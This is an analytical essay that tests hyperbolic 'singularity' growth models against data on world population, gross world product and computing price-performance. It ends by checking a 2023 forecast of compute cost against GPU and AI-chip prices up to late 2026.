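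The choice of data also greatly changes the predicted singularity date. Downey, in *The World Population Singularity*, fitted a hyperbola by trial and error to estimates from 10,000 BCE to 1950 and got a singularity in 2100. His data end only a few years before von Foerster's, but his singularity date is 73 years later. Downey's curve looks like a good fit on a chart of all twelve thousand years, but its growth rate for 1950 is 0.67% a year, well under half the real rate. Downey notes that the most recent data lie above the curve and rise more steeply.

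Yakovenko's 2025 refit is the most interesting because it uses data up to 2023 and still gives a near singularity date. He plots the reciprocal of population, 1/N, which for a hyperbola with an exponent of 1 is a straight line that reaches zero at t_s. From about 1700 to 2000 the points follow a straight line that, when extended, reaches zero in 2030. He attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

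For the period before 1700, Yakovenko fits a slower curve that also ends in a singularity, but in the year 3130. An analyst in 1700 using his data and formula would have put the date about eleven centuries too late, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about Charlemagne and Elizabeth I. The date moved because the growth process changed in a way that could not be seen in the earlier data.

After 2000, the values of 1/N rise above the straight line, so Yakovenko replaces the line with a curve that comes close to zero and turns back up:

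1/N = √[(t_s − t)² + τ²] / C

Here C is 263 billion and τ, which sets how early the curve bends away, is 32 years. In this model, population peaks at C/τ, or about 8.2 billion, in 2030, and then falls symmetrically, reaching 5.8 billion by 2062. The full version includes a small correction for the earliest decades.

In this fit, 2030 is therefore the date of a peak rather than a singularity, and it is only weak confirmation of von Foerster's 2026. The new curve always lies above its own straight line, so the line has to pass slightly below the data, and Yakovenko explains that this requirement pushes t_s to an early year. The years 2040 and 2050 also give decent fits to the data up to 2000 alone. Johansen and Sornette had tried all three dates and found that the exponent rises with the date, from 0.88 for 2030 to 1.01 for 2040 and 1.14 for 2050. Yakovenko gets a firm date by fixing the exponent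 at 1 and choosing one particular way for the hyperbola to end.

Comparing growth rates is again more revealing than comparing levels. Yakovenko shows that his curve matches population closely from 1700 to 2023, but its growth rate peaks at about 1.6% in the late 1990s, whereas the actual rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968. The curve starts to slow three decades late and then slows too sharply. Between 2020 and 2026 it grows by about 0.7% a year, compared with about 0.85% in the UN figures.

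The UN's current estimate of 8.3 billion is slightly above the predicted maximum. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run a little lower, so this alone isn't decisive. But the UN expects growth to continue until the mid-2080s, with a peak of 10.3 billion. Even a much lower forecast by Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, described in APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* (2026), peaks at about 9 billion in 2056. Yakovenko allows that the decline may come a decade or two after 2030, a delay he considers minor on the scale of human history. Such a delay would matter little to his historical argument, but it would make 2030 a poor forecast.

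The refit supports the view that population grew roughly hyperbolically for about three centuries, but it does not show that the old singularity date had any predictive value.

### Gross world product and the year 2047

Roodman applied the same idea to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because he considers it a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. His series starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people times a subsistence income of $400 a year, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019, all in 1990 dollars. Most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800, so the early part of the series is largely population multiplied by a nearly constant income, and only the last two centuries provide a test separate from population.

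A smooth hyperbola has no room for the Black Death or a world war. Roodman therefore used a stochastic equation, in which chance events push output off its path and growth continues from wherever it lands. The equation has the form

dY = (s Y^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ Y^(1+B/2) dW

Y is gross world product and dW is a random shock over the short interval dt. The term with s is the feedback that makes growth accelerate when B is positive, and the term with δ adds ordinary exponential growth or decay. The last term scales the shocks so that the variance of the percentage shocks rises with Y^B, as the feedback part of the growth rate does. Faster growth should therefore also be more erratic.

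After fitting the four constants, Roodman simulated 10,000 histories from 10,000 BCE onwards. Early luck greatly affects the results. In a smaller batch of twenty, one economy reached infinity by 3000 BCE, while others had not done so by 5000 CE. When the simulations start from actual output in 2019, the median singularity year is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability of never reaching a singularity is 1 in 10^69. That figure is almost no guide to the chance that world output will really explode, because it assumes the equation is correct, and Roodman notes that his ranges leave out uncertainty about the model's structure.

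When Roodman fitted the equation to the whole series, actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. He then ran a stricter test, a hindcast of output at each of 14 dates from 1600 to 2019 using only data up to the previous date. For 1820, he fitted the equation to data up to 1700 and simulated many paths from 1700 to 1820. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of these paths. If the equation were right, the 14 percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and none should help to predict the next.

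Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the equation's predictions, even though the fit for 1870 already included the rapid growth up to 1820. If the 14 results were independent, the chance of three in a row above the 90th percentile would be about 1%. Since 1990, output has been lower than predicted four times in a row. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the equation predicts.

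The excellent fit to the whole series thus obscures two long runs of errors in opposite directions. Someone fitting all the data can choose constants that make the curve pass between them, but a forecaster in 1700 or 1990 could not, because the later data did not yet exist.

Roodman still doesn't dismiss the model, because standard economics contains the same feedback. In his example, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Suppose investment doubles all four inputs over a generation. Doubling the first three doubles output, and better technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. If investment also quadruples, each input gains four units in the next generation, rising from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. Robert Solow's older growth models don't produce this acceleration because they assume that technology improves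 at a fixed rate, however rich the world becomes. Economists such as Nordhaus have tried to test whether output does drive technology in this way.

Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the growth process is unstable. He thinks another economic explosion will follow if the long-run pattern continues, most plausibly caused by AI. He is unsure whether the slow growth of recent decades is permanent or a pause that could last a century, since earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation.

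The years since Roodman's study provide a short test of his model. Its simplest version, a smooth hyperbola that ends in 2047, puts output at $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. Those two values imply an exponent of about 1.8, which gives growth of 6.6% a year in 2020 and 8.5% in 2026. On that curve, output would have risen by about 42% between 2019 and 2024, but the International Monetary Fund estimates that it rose by about 15%.

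The pandemic explains part of the shortfall. But from 2022 to 2024 growth was about 3.5% a year, roughly half of what the curve required. Even with the singularity moved to 2063, the late end of Roodman's range, the curve would require growth of about 4.4% in 2022. Five years of data can't rule out a model that allows for random setbacks, and a burst of growth could still bring output back to the curve. So far, though, the new data extend the run of low results that began in 1990.

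Keeping the exponent at 1.8 but using the recent growth rate of 3.5% puts the singularity in the 2070s. If growth stays at that rate, the predicted date will also move one year later with each passing year.

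## Computing hardware since the nineteenth century

Records of the speed and price of calculating machines go back to the nineteenth century. Nagy and colleagues used them in 2011 to test whether information technology improves exponentially or faster than that. Their study is the most direct published test of a finite-time singularity in computing power.

### Six series of records

The data came from a historical database that H. Koh and the MIT engineer Christopher Magee published in 2006. They measured what a technology does, regardless of its parts, so one series can run from punch cards to optical disks.

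| Function | Performance | Performance for the money | Technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | megabits per cubic centimetre | megabits per dollar | punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic and optical disks |
| Transport | kilobits per second | kilobits per second, per kilometre and dollar | single, coaxial and optical cables |
| Calculation | millions of instructions per second (MIPS) | MIPS per dollar | mechanical calculators, then computers with vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits |

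Prices are in 2004 dollars, and five of the six series start in the nineteenth century. Only the two calculation series, MIPS per dollar and MIPS, concern compute. MIPS per dollar measures price-performance. MIPS gives the speed of the fastest single machine, which also depends on how much someone was willing to spend on it. None of the series covers training compute.

Koh and Magee fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series, which assumes exponential growth. In *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, Magee (2008) likewise described more than forty long-run technology trends as noisy exponentials, with rates of about 1% to 45% a year. His explanation was that performance reflects accumulated knowledge, so the improvement in any period is proportional to the performance already reached, which gives the exponential growth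 equation dy/dt = αy.

Two years later, Magee (2010), in *Towards quantification of the Role of Materials Innovation in overall Technological Development*, added that the effort people put into a technology also rises in proportion to its performance, but he kept the growth rate α constant. If knowledge and effort multiplied each other, dy/dt would be proportional to y², and y would follow a hyperbola with an exponent of 1. His theory therefore gives an exponential only if extra effort does little to speed up improvement. In 2008 Magee thought it did little, because research spending explained little of the difference in progress between industries.

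### How lambda produces a singularity

Nagy and colleagues examined the errors left over from Koh and Magee's straight-line fits and found that two assumptions failed, because the trends weren't straight on a logarithmic scale and the errors weren't independent of one another.

To relax the assumption of a straight line, they used the Box-Cox transformation, a standard tool for finding a scale on which data do form a straight line. It has one shape parameter, lambda (λ):

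f(y) = (y^λ − 1)/λ if λ is not zero, and f(y) = ln y if λ is zero

Setting f(y) equal to a straight line, α + βt, and solving for y gives

y = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

Differentiating this gives dy/dt = β y^(1−λ), which is the growth equation dy/dt = k y^(1+b) with k = β and b = −λ. Since q = 1/b, we get λ = −1/q.

If λ is below zero and β is positive, the curve is therefore a hyperbola, and the quantity in square brackets reaches zero at its singularity date:

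t_s = −(α + 1/λ)/β

If λ is zero, the curve is an exponential. If λ is above zero, y grows as a power of time and its growth rate keeps falling. The fit could therefore have shown a slowdown as easily as an acceleration, so it is a fairer test than fitting a hyperbola alone.

The doubling time implied by the current growth rate changes by λ ln 2 years per year, which is the slope of the doubling-time plot. With λ = −0.05, which corresponds to q = 20, the doubling time shortens by about 13 days each year.

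To relax the assumption that errors are independent, they let the correlation between the errors at times t and t′ be exp(−|t − t′|/ρ), where ρ is a decay time in years. With ρ = 10, for example, the correlation is 0.90 for errors one year apart and 0.05 for errors thirty years apart. This pattern fitted better than the three others they tried.

Hardware that is ahead of the trend one year is likely to be ahead the next year too, so treating the two years as independent would make an analyst too confident about λ. With ρ = 10, a century of data gives an estimate of the trend's average level about as precise as one from five or six independent observations, regardless of how many machines the data include.

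Even this allowance may be too small, because the model assumes that errors fade and hardware always drifts back to the fitted curve. In Farmer and Lafond's model, shocks are permanent, so a few lucky decades late in a record can bend the whole series upwards. A very large ρ makes errors nearly permanent, but a record only ten times as long as ρ gives a poor estimate of it.

### What the fits showed

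Lambda was negative and statistically significant for all six series, which rejects the exponential in each case. The six rejections are not independent, because a machine that sets a record for speed may also set one for speed per dollar, and any error in its figures would then affect both series.

Each fit also gives a singularity date, but Nagy and colleagues concluded that the standard errors were far too large for any of the dates to mean much.

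A rough calculation shows how unstable such dates can be. In *What Next?* (1999), the computer scientist Jim Gray described three periods in the price-performance of computing, which doubled every 7 years from 1890 to 1960, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year from 1985 onwards. If each doubling time is plotted at the middle of its period, a straight line through the two earlier points reaches zero in 1992, and one through the two later points reaches zero in about 2009. One more period of data thus moves the singularity date by 17 years, and both dates have passed.

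Gray's figures don't fit either accelerating curve well. The flattening of the line counts against a single hyperbola. The doubling time would shrink by a constant percentage each year on a double exponential, but it shrank by 2.4% a year and then by 3.7%. Gray's figures are three rounded averages over overlapping periods, so they illustrate the problem but can't settle it.

Nagy and colleagues then compared four curves on each series using BIC. The exponential has four parameters, the hyperbola and the double exponential have five each, and the piecewise exponential has six, including two in each curve that describe the errors. For a series of 30 records, each additional parameter adds about 3.4 points to the BIC penalty.

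Despite having the largest penalty, the piecewise exponential scored better than the hyperbola on all six series except kilobits per second. The hyperbola scored better than the double exponential on four of the six. The differences were too small for a clear ranking, and the authors could reject only the exponential. AIC, a similar criterion with a smaller penalty, gave similar results.

They also rejected it in favour of the piecewise exponential for all six series, using a likelihood ratio test. That result is a little weaker than it looks, because the usual p-values don't account for the search for the best break date. If growth never changed pace, there is no true break date, and the search gives the piecewise curve many chances to fit noise, so the p-values tend to be too small. The evidence from λ does not have this problem.

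Nagy and colleagues expected the piecewise exponential to forecast badly despite its scores, because a model that allows one unexplained change of pace gives no reason to rule out another. That is a fair objection to using it for forecasts, but growth may still have had a break. The economist William Nordhaus had found a major break in the growth of computer speeds around the Second World War. Amaya and Magee (2008), in *The Progress in Wireless Data Transport*, found a sharper one in wireless throughput, which rose 5% a year until the late 1970s and more than 50% a year after the introduction of cellular networks. A hyperbola fitted across that break would have a singularity date, even though growth was steady on both sides of it.

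### A century of agreement and a few decades of divergence

A good fit to a century of data is weak evidence about the next few decades. For example, if a measure of hardware follows a hyperbola with q = 20 and a singularity in 2050, it rises 3.5 billion-fold between 1900 and 2000, and its doubling time falls from 5.2 years to 1.7.

A double exponential that meets this hyperbola in 1900, 1950 and 2000 is never more than about a third away from it between those years. A piecewise exponential with a single break in 1963 stays within a factor of 1.5 of the hyperbola throughout the century. The best simple exponential is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, with errors reaching more than a factor of 4. Because real hardware data are noisy, an analyst could reject the simple exponential and still be unable to choose among the other three curves, as happened in 2011.

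The table extends the three curves beyond 2000. Each number is the total growth since 1900 in powers of ten, so a difference of 1 means a tenfold difference in level.

| Year | Piecewise exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 9.4 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 2010 | 10.7 | 11.2 | 11.5 |
| 2020 | 12.0 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| 2030 | 13.3 | 15.0 | 17.5 |
| 2040 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 23.5 |
| 2050 | 15.9 | 19.8 | infinite |

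Fitting the curves to the same century of data can remove most of the differences between them over that period. The data end in 2000, and the curves then diverge. The hyperbola is twice as high as the double exponential in 2010, about nine times as high in 2020, and almost 300 times as high in 2030.

The ceiling of an S-curve, like the singularity date of a hyperbola, lies outside the data, and an analyst can't estimate it well from the early part of the curve. Magee fitted an S-curve to the data behind Gordon Moore's original forecast of the number of components on a chip and got a ceiling below 10,000. By 2008 the number had reached about a billion.

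The studies by Magee's group that favour exponentials don't contradict the 2011 result as much as they seem to. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) describes how that work grew to cover 73 performance measures in 28 areas of technology. But an exponential can fit a few decades of growth very well even if the growth rate would be different in another period. In the 2006 study, Koh and Magee assumed that each series had a constant growth rate when they estimated it, so they did not test whether the rate was rising.

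### Record values and mechanical calculators

Following Koh and Magee, Nagy and colleagues kept only the data points that beat every earlier one. This series of records is well defined even when the database leaves out many ordinary machines, but it has some side effects.

One is that the record depends on how many machines the database covers. Suppose the machines of a given year scatter around the typical machine with a standard deviation of a factor of 3. The best of ten machines is then usually about 5 times as good as the typical one, and the best of a hundred about 16 times as good. If the database covers ten times as many machines per year in 2000 as in 1900, that by itself raises the record by a factor of about 3. This would hardly matter if the increase were spread over the century. But if most of it came in the last twenty years, it could explain a noticeable part of the upward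 bend, because the best simple exponential in the example above is wrong by only a factor of about 4.

More seriously, including only record-setting machines can hide a slowdown at the end of the series. If nothing beats the best machine for five years, those years contribute no data points, and the series ends five years earlier. The method is therefore slow to detect a slowdown, which would be evidence against a hyperbola.

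A single error can also distort the results more than usual, because an overstated record displaces all the correct values below it. Nagy and colleagues removed a 2001 Alpha Server after Magee confirmed that its figures in the database were wrong.

The early data come from mechanical calculators, which improved slowly. Nordhaus's *The Progress of Computing* describes a 1909 comparison in which trained clerks added columns of numbers about six times as fast with a Burroughs calculator as by hand. Such a machine can't work faster than its operator presses the keys. Electronic computers removed that limit, so a series that includes both kinds would show a large increase in growth even if each kind had improved at its own steady rate. This is a good reason to expect a break in the calculation series around the 1940s, and may help explain why the piecewise exponential scored so well on them.

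Mechanical calculators can't fully explain the acceleration in computing. Gray's doubling time fell from 2.3 years to one year within the electronic era, and the exponential also failed to fit storage and bandwidth, which don't involve calculators. But Nagy and colleagues did not report fits starting later, such as in 1945, which would have shown how much of the acceleration depends on the mechanical era.

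Other historical studies of computing give only limited independent support. According to AI Impacts' *Computing hardware performance data collections*, Nordhaus's dataset and Koh and Magee's both built on an older one by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Nordhaus's break and the 2011 hyperbola are therefore based partly on data from the same machines.

### The hyperbola as a sign of a coming change

Three of the four authors, Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), argued separately in *The singularity as a phase transition* for taking hyperbolic growth seriously, saying that people dismiss it for the wrong reason. Ray Kurzweil, for example, derived equations with a singularity in his *Singularity is Near Appendix* but preferred a double exponential, partly because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine. In their view, a hyperbola implies a change in the process behind the growth, rather than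 infinite knowledge. The change must come before the singularity date because the curve has no continuation beyond it.

Their main example was the 1960 population forecast. They pointed out that falling fertility had begun to break the hyperbolic trend long before 2026 and counted this as the kind of change their interpretation predicts.

Nagy and colleagues also proposed a theory of what might produce the hyperbola. They assumed that an innovation needs many components, each ready at a random time, and arrives when the last of them is ready. If the costs of independent technologies add together, the innovation's cost must be proportional to −ln F(t), where F(t) is the probability that it has arrived by time t. The latest of many random times usually follows one of three standard distributions, and substituting these into the cost formula gives exactly the family of curves with λ.

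The sign of λ depends on the distribution. It is negative if there is a latest possible date for the components to be ready. On that date F reaches 1, the cost reaches zero and performance becomes infinite. The theory explains why this family of curves is a natural one to fit, but not why there should be a singularity, because taking λ to be negative already means assuming that such a date exists.

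The change-of-regime reading is very hard to refute in its general form. Infinite performance is impossible, so every hyperbolic trend must end before its singularity date, and the reading is consistent with growth then levelling off, collapsing or becoming exponential. It also allows the change to come at any time. Population left its hyperbola more than fifty years before the predicted date, and the authors still counted it as a success.

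The reading does rule out growth continuing past the singularity date along the same smooth curve. If hardware really follows the double exponential in the example above, then in 2050 its level would be finite and its growth rate would still be rising as it had since 1900. That would refute the claim that a change was coming, because the process would not have changed.

This test works only if the singularity date is fairly precise, however. If the standard error on 2050 were twenty years, growth could continue smoothly until 2080, and 2080 would still be within two standard errors of the predicted date. The dates fitted in 2011 were far too uncertain to serve as a deadline, so the prediction, though refutable in principle, could not be tested in practice.

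Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, extended Koh and Magee's MIPS per dollar data with newer processors and found that the exponential trend was continuing. This is only weak evidence against a hyperbola. In the example with a singularity in 2050, eight years of hyperbolic growth from 2006 would put hardware only 46% above an exponential that started at the same growth rate, and that gap would be almost invisible on a chart covering many powers of ten.

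The data on memory chips (DRAM) are more informative. Muehlhauser and Rieber cite figures from a standard textbook on computer design showing that the capacity of a chip quadrupled every three years for two decades, doubled every two years from 1998, and then doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. The doubling time rose from a year and a half to four years, whereas hyperbolic growth requires it to fall. The storage technologies in the 2011 study include magnetic disks but not memory chips. The price per gigabyte of magnetic disks fell for about thirty years, then was roughly flat for a time after floods hit factories in Thailand in 2011.

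A supporter of the change-of-regime reading could say that these slowdowns are the predicted change, while a critic could say they show that the hyperbola was wrong. The reading in its general form cannot settle this disagreement, because it includes no earliest date for the change and no description of growth afterwards.

A stronger version would set both dates in advance. For example, the forecast could be that the doubling time of MIPS per dollar will keep falling along its fitted line until at least 2035 and will have permanently left that line by 2045. Growth that levelled off in 2025 would refute the first half of that forecast.

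## Computing power per dollar since 2023

A forecast of computing power per dollar made in 2023 includes a number and a year. It is based on a curve that the inventor Ray Kurzweil published more than twenty years earlier.

### Kurzweil's double exponential

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. The points curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale. He estimated that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

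His explanation has two parts. Better computers help people design the next ones, which gives exponential growth. As computing gets cheaper, people also put more resources into improving it, so the growth rate itself rises. The appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), turns this into an equation. Computing power per dollar is proportional to W, the knowledge of how to build computers, and the resources spent on it grow exponentially at a rate c. Then

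dW/dt = k e^(ct) W

and the solution is a double exponential.

The appendix also solves the hyperbolic equation, dW/dt = W^a with a above 1. Kurzweil rejected the hyperbola because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine and thought the data matched a double exponential.

Kurzweil's objection that knowledge can't be infinite is weak, as it is against any hyperbolic model. His equation also doesn't quite match his explanation. In the 2001 essay, resources grow because computing has become more cost-effective, so they should depend on knowledge (W) rather than on time. If they are proportional to any positive power of W, the equation becomes the hyperbolic one he rejected. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved a similar equation and was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce a singularity. Kurzweil's appendix has a second version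 in which the extra term is W ln W, and this does give a double exponential. He justifies the logarithm by arguing that a network's value to each user grows with the logarithm of its size.

Kurzweil's three doubling times give little support to his double exponential. On a double exponential, doubling times shrink by a constant percentage each year, but these shrink by 1.4% a year and then by 2.7%. Plotted at the middle of their periods, they lie close to a straight line that reaches zero around 2010, as they would on a hyperbola. They are rounded averages, so they can't establish a hyperbola either, and Nagy and colleagues could not clearly distinguish the two curves with better data.

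Kurzweil's fitted formula for calculations per second per $1,000 is

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil's model has a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.9 years in 2023. It reaches 10^16, his estimate of the human brain's capacity, in about 2023 and 10^17 in about 2026. The book's main text puts 10^17 later, in the early 2030s, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*.

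### The 2023 forecast

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that analysts who find doubling times of two or three years are looking at too short a period. Its author added the AMD RX 7600 graphics card, which performs 21.4 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) and cost $270, to Kurzweil's chart. A curve fitted by eye then gave a doubling time of 0.93 years. The author expected computing to become roughly 10 times cheaper by 2030 on an exponential trend and closer to 1,000 times cheaper on the accelerating one. The post describes these numbers as rough, and in the comments the author guessed that the accelerating trend would make computing at least 100 times cheaper.

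With a doubling time of 0.93 years, computing power per dollar grows 184-fold in seven years if the doubling time stays constant, or about 230-fold if the growth rate rises as it does in Kurzweil's formula. Neither gain reaches 1,000-fold, a figure that baffled one commenter.

The rest may come from the starting point. Kurzweil's formula gives 10^16 calculations per second per $1,000 in 2023, while the RX 7600 delivered 8 × 10^13, less than a hundredth as much. Inflation explains less than a factor of two of the gap. A thousandfold gain from the card's level would reach 8 × 10^16 in 2030, close to the forecast in the book's main text. So the larger number may include some catching up to the formula, although the post claims that recent hardware is still on trend. The author couldn't find out how Kurzweil drew the trend band on his chart, which may differ from the formula.

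After three years, the exponential forecast implies a gain of 10^(3/7), or about 2.7-fold. The 0.93-year doubling time implies a 9.4-fold gain, and steady growth to 1,000-fold over seven years implies a 19-fold gain. A reasonable test of the accelerating curve is therefore whether the gain is at least 9-fold.

The rise in the growth rate accounts for only about 4% of the predicted ninefold gain over three years, so the test mainly shows whether performance per dollar doubles every eleven months or every two years. A gain well below ninefold would count against this curve, but not against a super-exponential curve that starts from a lower growth rate.

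### Graphics cards at equal precision

Chips can do more operations per second when each number has fewer bits, so a fair comparison has to use the same number format throughout. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit numbers, or FP32. The RX 7600's 21.4 TFLOP/s is also an FP32 figure.

AMD rates its newer RX 9060 at almost exactly the same FP32 speed as the RX 7600, and Tom's Hardware gives its list price as $269, so it offers no improvement in speed per dollar. The RX 9070 XT, rated at 48.7 TFLOP/s with a list price of $599, offers about 3% more per dollar than the RX 7600 did. Other cards do worse, especially at the prices shops charged in late 2026.

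| Card | FP32 TFLOP/s | List price | Late-2026 price | Performance per dollar at list price (RX 7600 = 1) | At late-2026 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RX 9070 GRE | 34.3 | $549 | $619 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| RTX 5050 | 13.2 | $250 | $420 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| RTX 5090 | 104.8 | $1,999 | $6,919 | 0.66 | 0.19 |

The speeds are the manufacturers' ratings. The late-2026 prices come from Tom's Hardware's *This $619 PowerColor Radeon RX 9070 GRE is the cheapest around*, TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) and Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, in that order. Adjusting for three years of inflation would raise all the ratios by about 8%, which makes no important difference.

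Graphics cards usually get cheaper after launch. The previous generation's RTX 4060 launched at $299 and at one point sold for $259. In 2026 prices rose instead, which Bendle's *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (2026) attributes to rising memory costs and a lack of sale discounts. TechSpot tracks the cheapest card in stock in each of ten countries and found that prices had risen 35% in three months. Buyers also got less at list price. The Radeon RX 9070 GRE launched at $549, the same price as the RX 9070 a year earlier, with 85% as many cores (Ars Technica, *AMD's Radeon RX 9070 GRE is a disappointing way to spend $549*, 2026).

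The cause is a shortage of memory chips. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which competes for factory capacity with the ordinary memory in graphics cards. Engadget cites a JP Morgan estimate that ordinary memory prices will have risen 400% between 2024 and the end of 2026. The chairman of SK Hynix, a memory maker, expects production to stay about 20% behind demand until at least 2030, which would cover the whole forecast period. Others expect a large amount of new supply in 2029.

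List prices are the better guide to how fast chip technology is improving, because shop prices also reflect shortages. But the forecast was about how much computing power a dollar buys, so shop prices are the right ones for testing it. None of these cards comes near 2.7 at either price, let alone 9.

The gain looks much larger if the comparison ignores precision. Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion operations per second, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips half of the values in a calculation. Comparing it with the RX 7600's 32-bit speed gives a 21-fold gain per dollar at list price, or 10.6-fold without sparsity. Anyone comparing advertised speeds would therefore conclude that the accelerating forecast was on schedule. At the late-2026 price, the gain is only 6-fold, even with sparsity.

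Nearly all of that gain comes from the change of format. The table in the 2023 post lists Nvidia's RTX 4090 at 83 TFLOP/s for 8-bit numbers, but a commenter explained that this was its speed at 16 and 32 bits, and that its 8-bit speed was about 660. The RTX 5090's 8-bit speed is 838. At list prices, that is only about 1% more per dollar than the RTX 4090. Lower precision does help AI developers, whose models can often use it, but it can't provide gains for long, since a 4-bit number can be halved only twice before it reaches one bit.

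### AI chips

AI companies mostly buy chips other than graphics cards. Epoch AI's price-performance series covers 24 AI chips, weighted by how much buyers spent on each. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so a chip that does twice as many operations per second as another, at half the precision, gets the same score.

The growth rate of 49% a year has a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Over three years, that rate multiplies computing power per dollar by 3.3, with a range of 2.5 to 4.6. AI chips have therefore improved slightly faster than the post's exponential and much more slowly than its accelerating curve.

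The underlying data stop at the end of 2025, although Epoch AI's dashboard still showed the same rate in November 2026. Between the last quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, performance per dollar rose 2.6-fold, compared with the 1.9-fold rise implied by the exponential and the 4.4-fold rise implied by the accelerating curve. To reach the pass mark on time, performance per dollar would have had to rise about another 3.5-fold in 2026, after a 1.8-fold rise in 2025. The memory shortage makes that very unlikely. Engadget reports that the memory maker Micron has already sold most of its 2027 high-bandwidth memory at much higher prices than in 2026.

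In Epoch AI's series, performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. An analyst who looked only at the data after mid-2024 might think that growth had returned to Kurzweil's curve.

A longer comparison, however, shows no sign of acceleration, though it covers only two chips. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, delivers 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did at its launch in 2016. That is growth of 49% a year over nine years, the same rate as since 2023. Under Kurzweil's formula, the gain would have been about 800-fold.

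### Physical limits and falling prices

Several commenters on the 2023 post doubted that physics would allow the accelerating curve. One cited Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The commenter thought a working chip would need more than 100 kT, or about 4 × 10^-19 joules, because otherwise random heat would cause too many errors.

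Current chips still use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, draws about 700 watts and performs about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, so each operation takes about 3.5 × 10^-13 joules. If an operation erases a thousand bits, which is only a guess, the practical minimum is about 850 times lower. Landauer's limit would then not rule out a large gain by 2030. But if energy efficiency had to improve at the rate in Kurzweil's formula, chips would reach the limit in about 2031. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could go further but would need extra steps and memory.

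Transistors can't shrink below the size of an atom, which is a more immediate problem. Kurzweil himself expected them to stop shrinking by 2019, when their features would be a few atoms wide.

The post's author replied that the forecast concerns price-performance, and that prices can fall without chips getting any faster. That is a good answer to the objection based on Landauer's limit, which applies to energy and not to the price of a chip. Another commenter, a former chip designer, used Nvidia's and AMD's accounts to estimate how far prices could fall. In its 2024 financial year, Nvidia had revenue of $61 billion and spent $17 billion on making and delivering its products. If it had charged only that cost, performance per dollar would have been 3.6 times as high. The same calculation for AMD gives a factor of 1.9. At those prices, neither company would have had any money for research.

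In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e scores about 2.5 times as high per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google designs its own chips and pays its manufacturing partners a smaller margin than Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia. A third commenter cited reports that Nvidia's profit on an H100 was 80% to 90% of its price, which would allow a 5- to 10-fold price cut. But a company can give up its margin only once, and even a 10-fold cut would provide only three years of growth at the post's doubling time. After that, manufacturing costs would have to keep falling. Price changes can also reduce computing power per dollar, as they did in 2026, when cards became much more expensive without becoming slower.

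### A new paradigm by 2030

The post's main defence against evidence of slow growth is that every computing technology follows an S-curve. Kurzweil counted five such technologies, or paradigms, in the twentieth century: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Progress in each one eventually slowed, and another took over. On this view, a few years of GPU data show only that the GPU paradigm is flattening, and the next paradigm will return growth to the long-term trend. The author conceded that a new paradigm might not arrive.

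Muehlhauser and Rieber's 2014 review contains a small example of this. Processor clock speeds stopped rising exponentially in 2004, well below the projection in Kurzweil's book, but the number of transistors per chip kept growing because manufacturers put several processor cores on each chip. Muehlhauser and Rieber could not find Kurzweil's data sources for computations per dollar, so they extended Koh and Magee's series instead. The steady exponential growth they found is also only weak evidence against Kurzweil's curve, because from 2006 to 2014 the curve rises only 29% more than an exponential with the same initial growth rate.

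Longer records support the defence less. The former chip designer compared the cheapest computing available in different years and found that a 100-fold gain took six years from 1997, nine years from 2003 and eleven years from 2012. The doubling time therefore rose from 0.9 years to 1.4 and then to 1.7, which is also Epoch AI's figure since 2023. In 2017, AI Impacts likewise found that growth in price-performance had slowed from its earlier rate of tenfold every four years.

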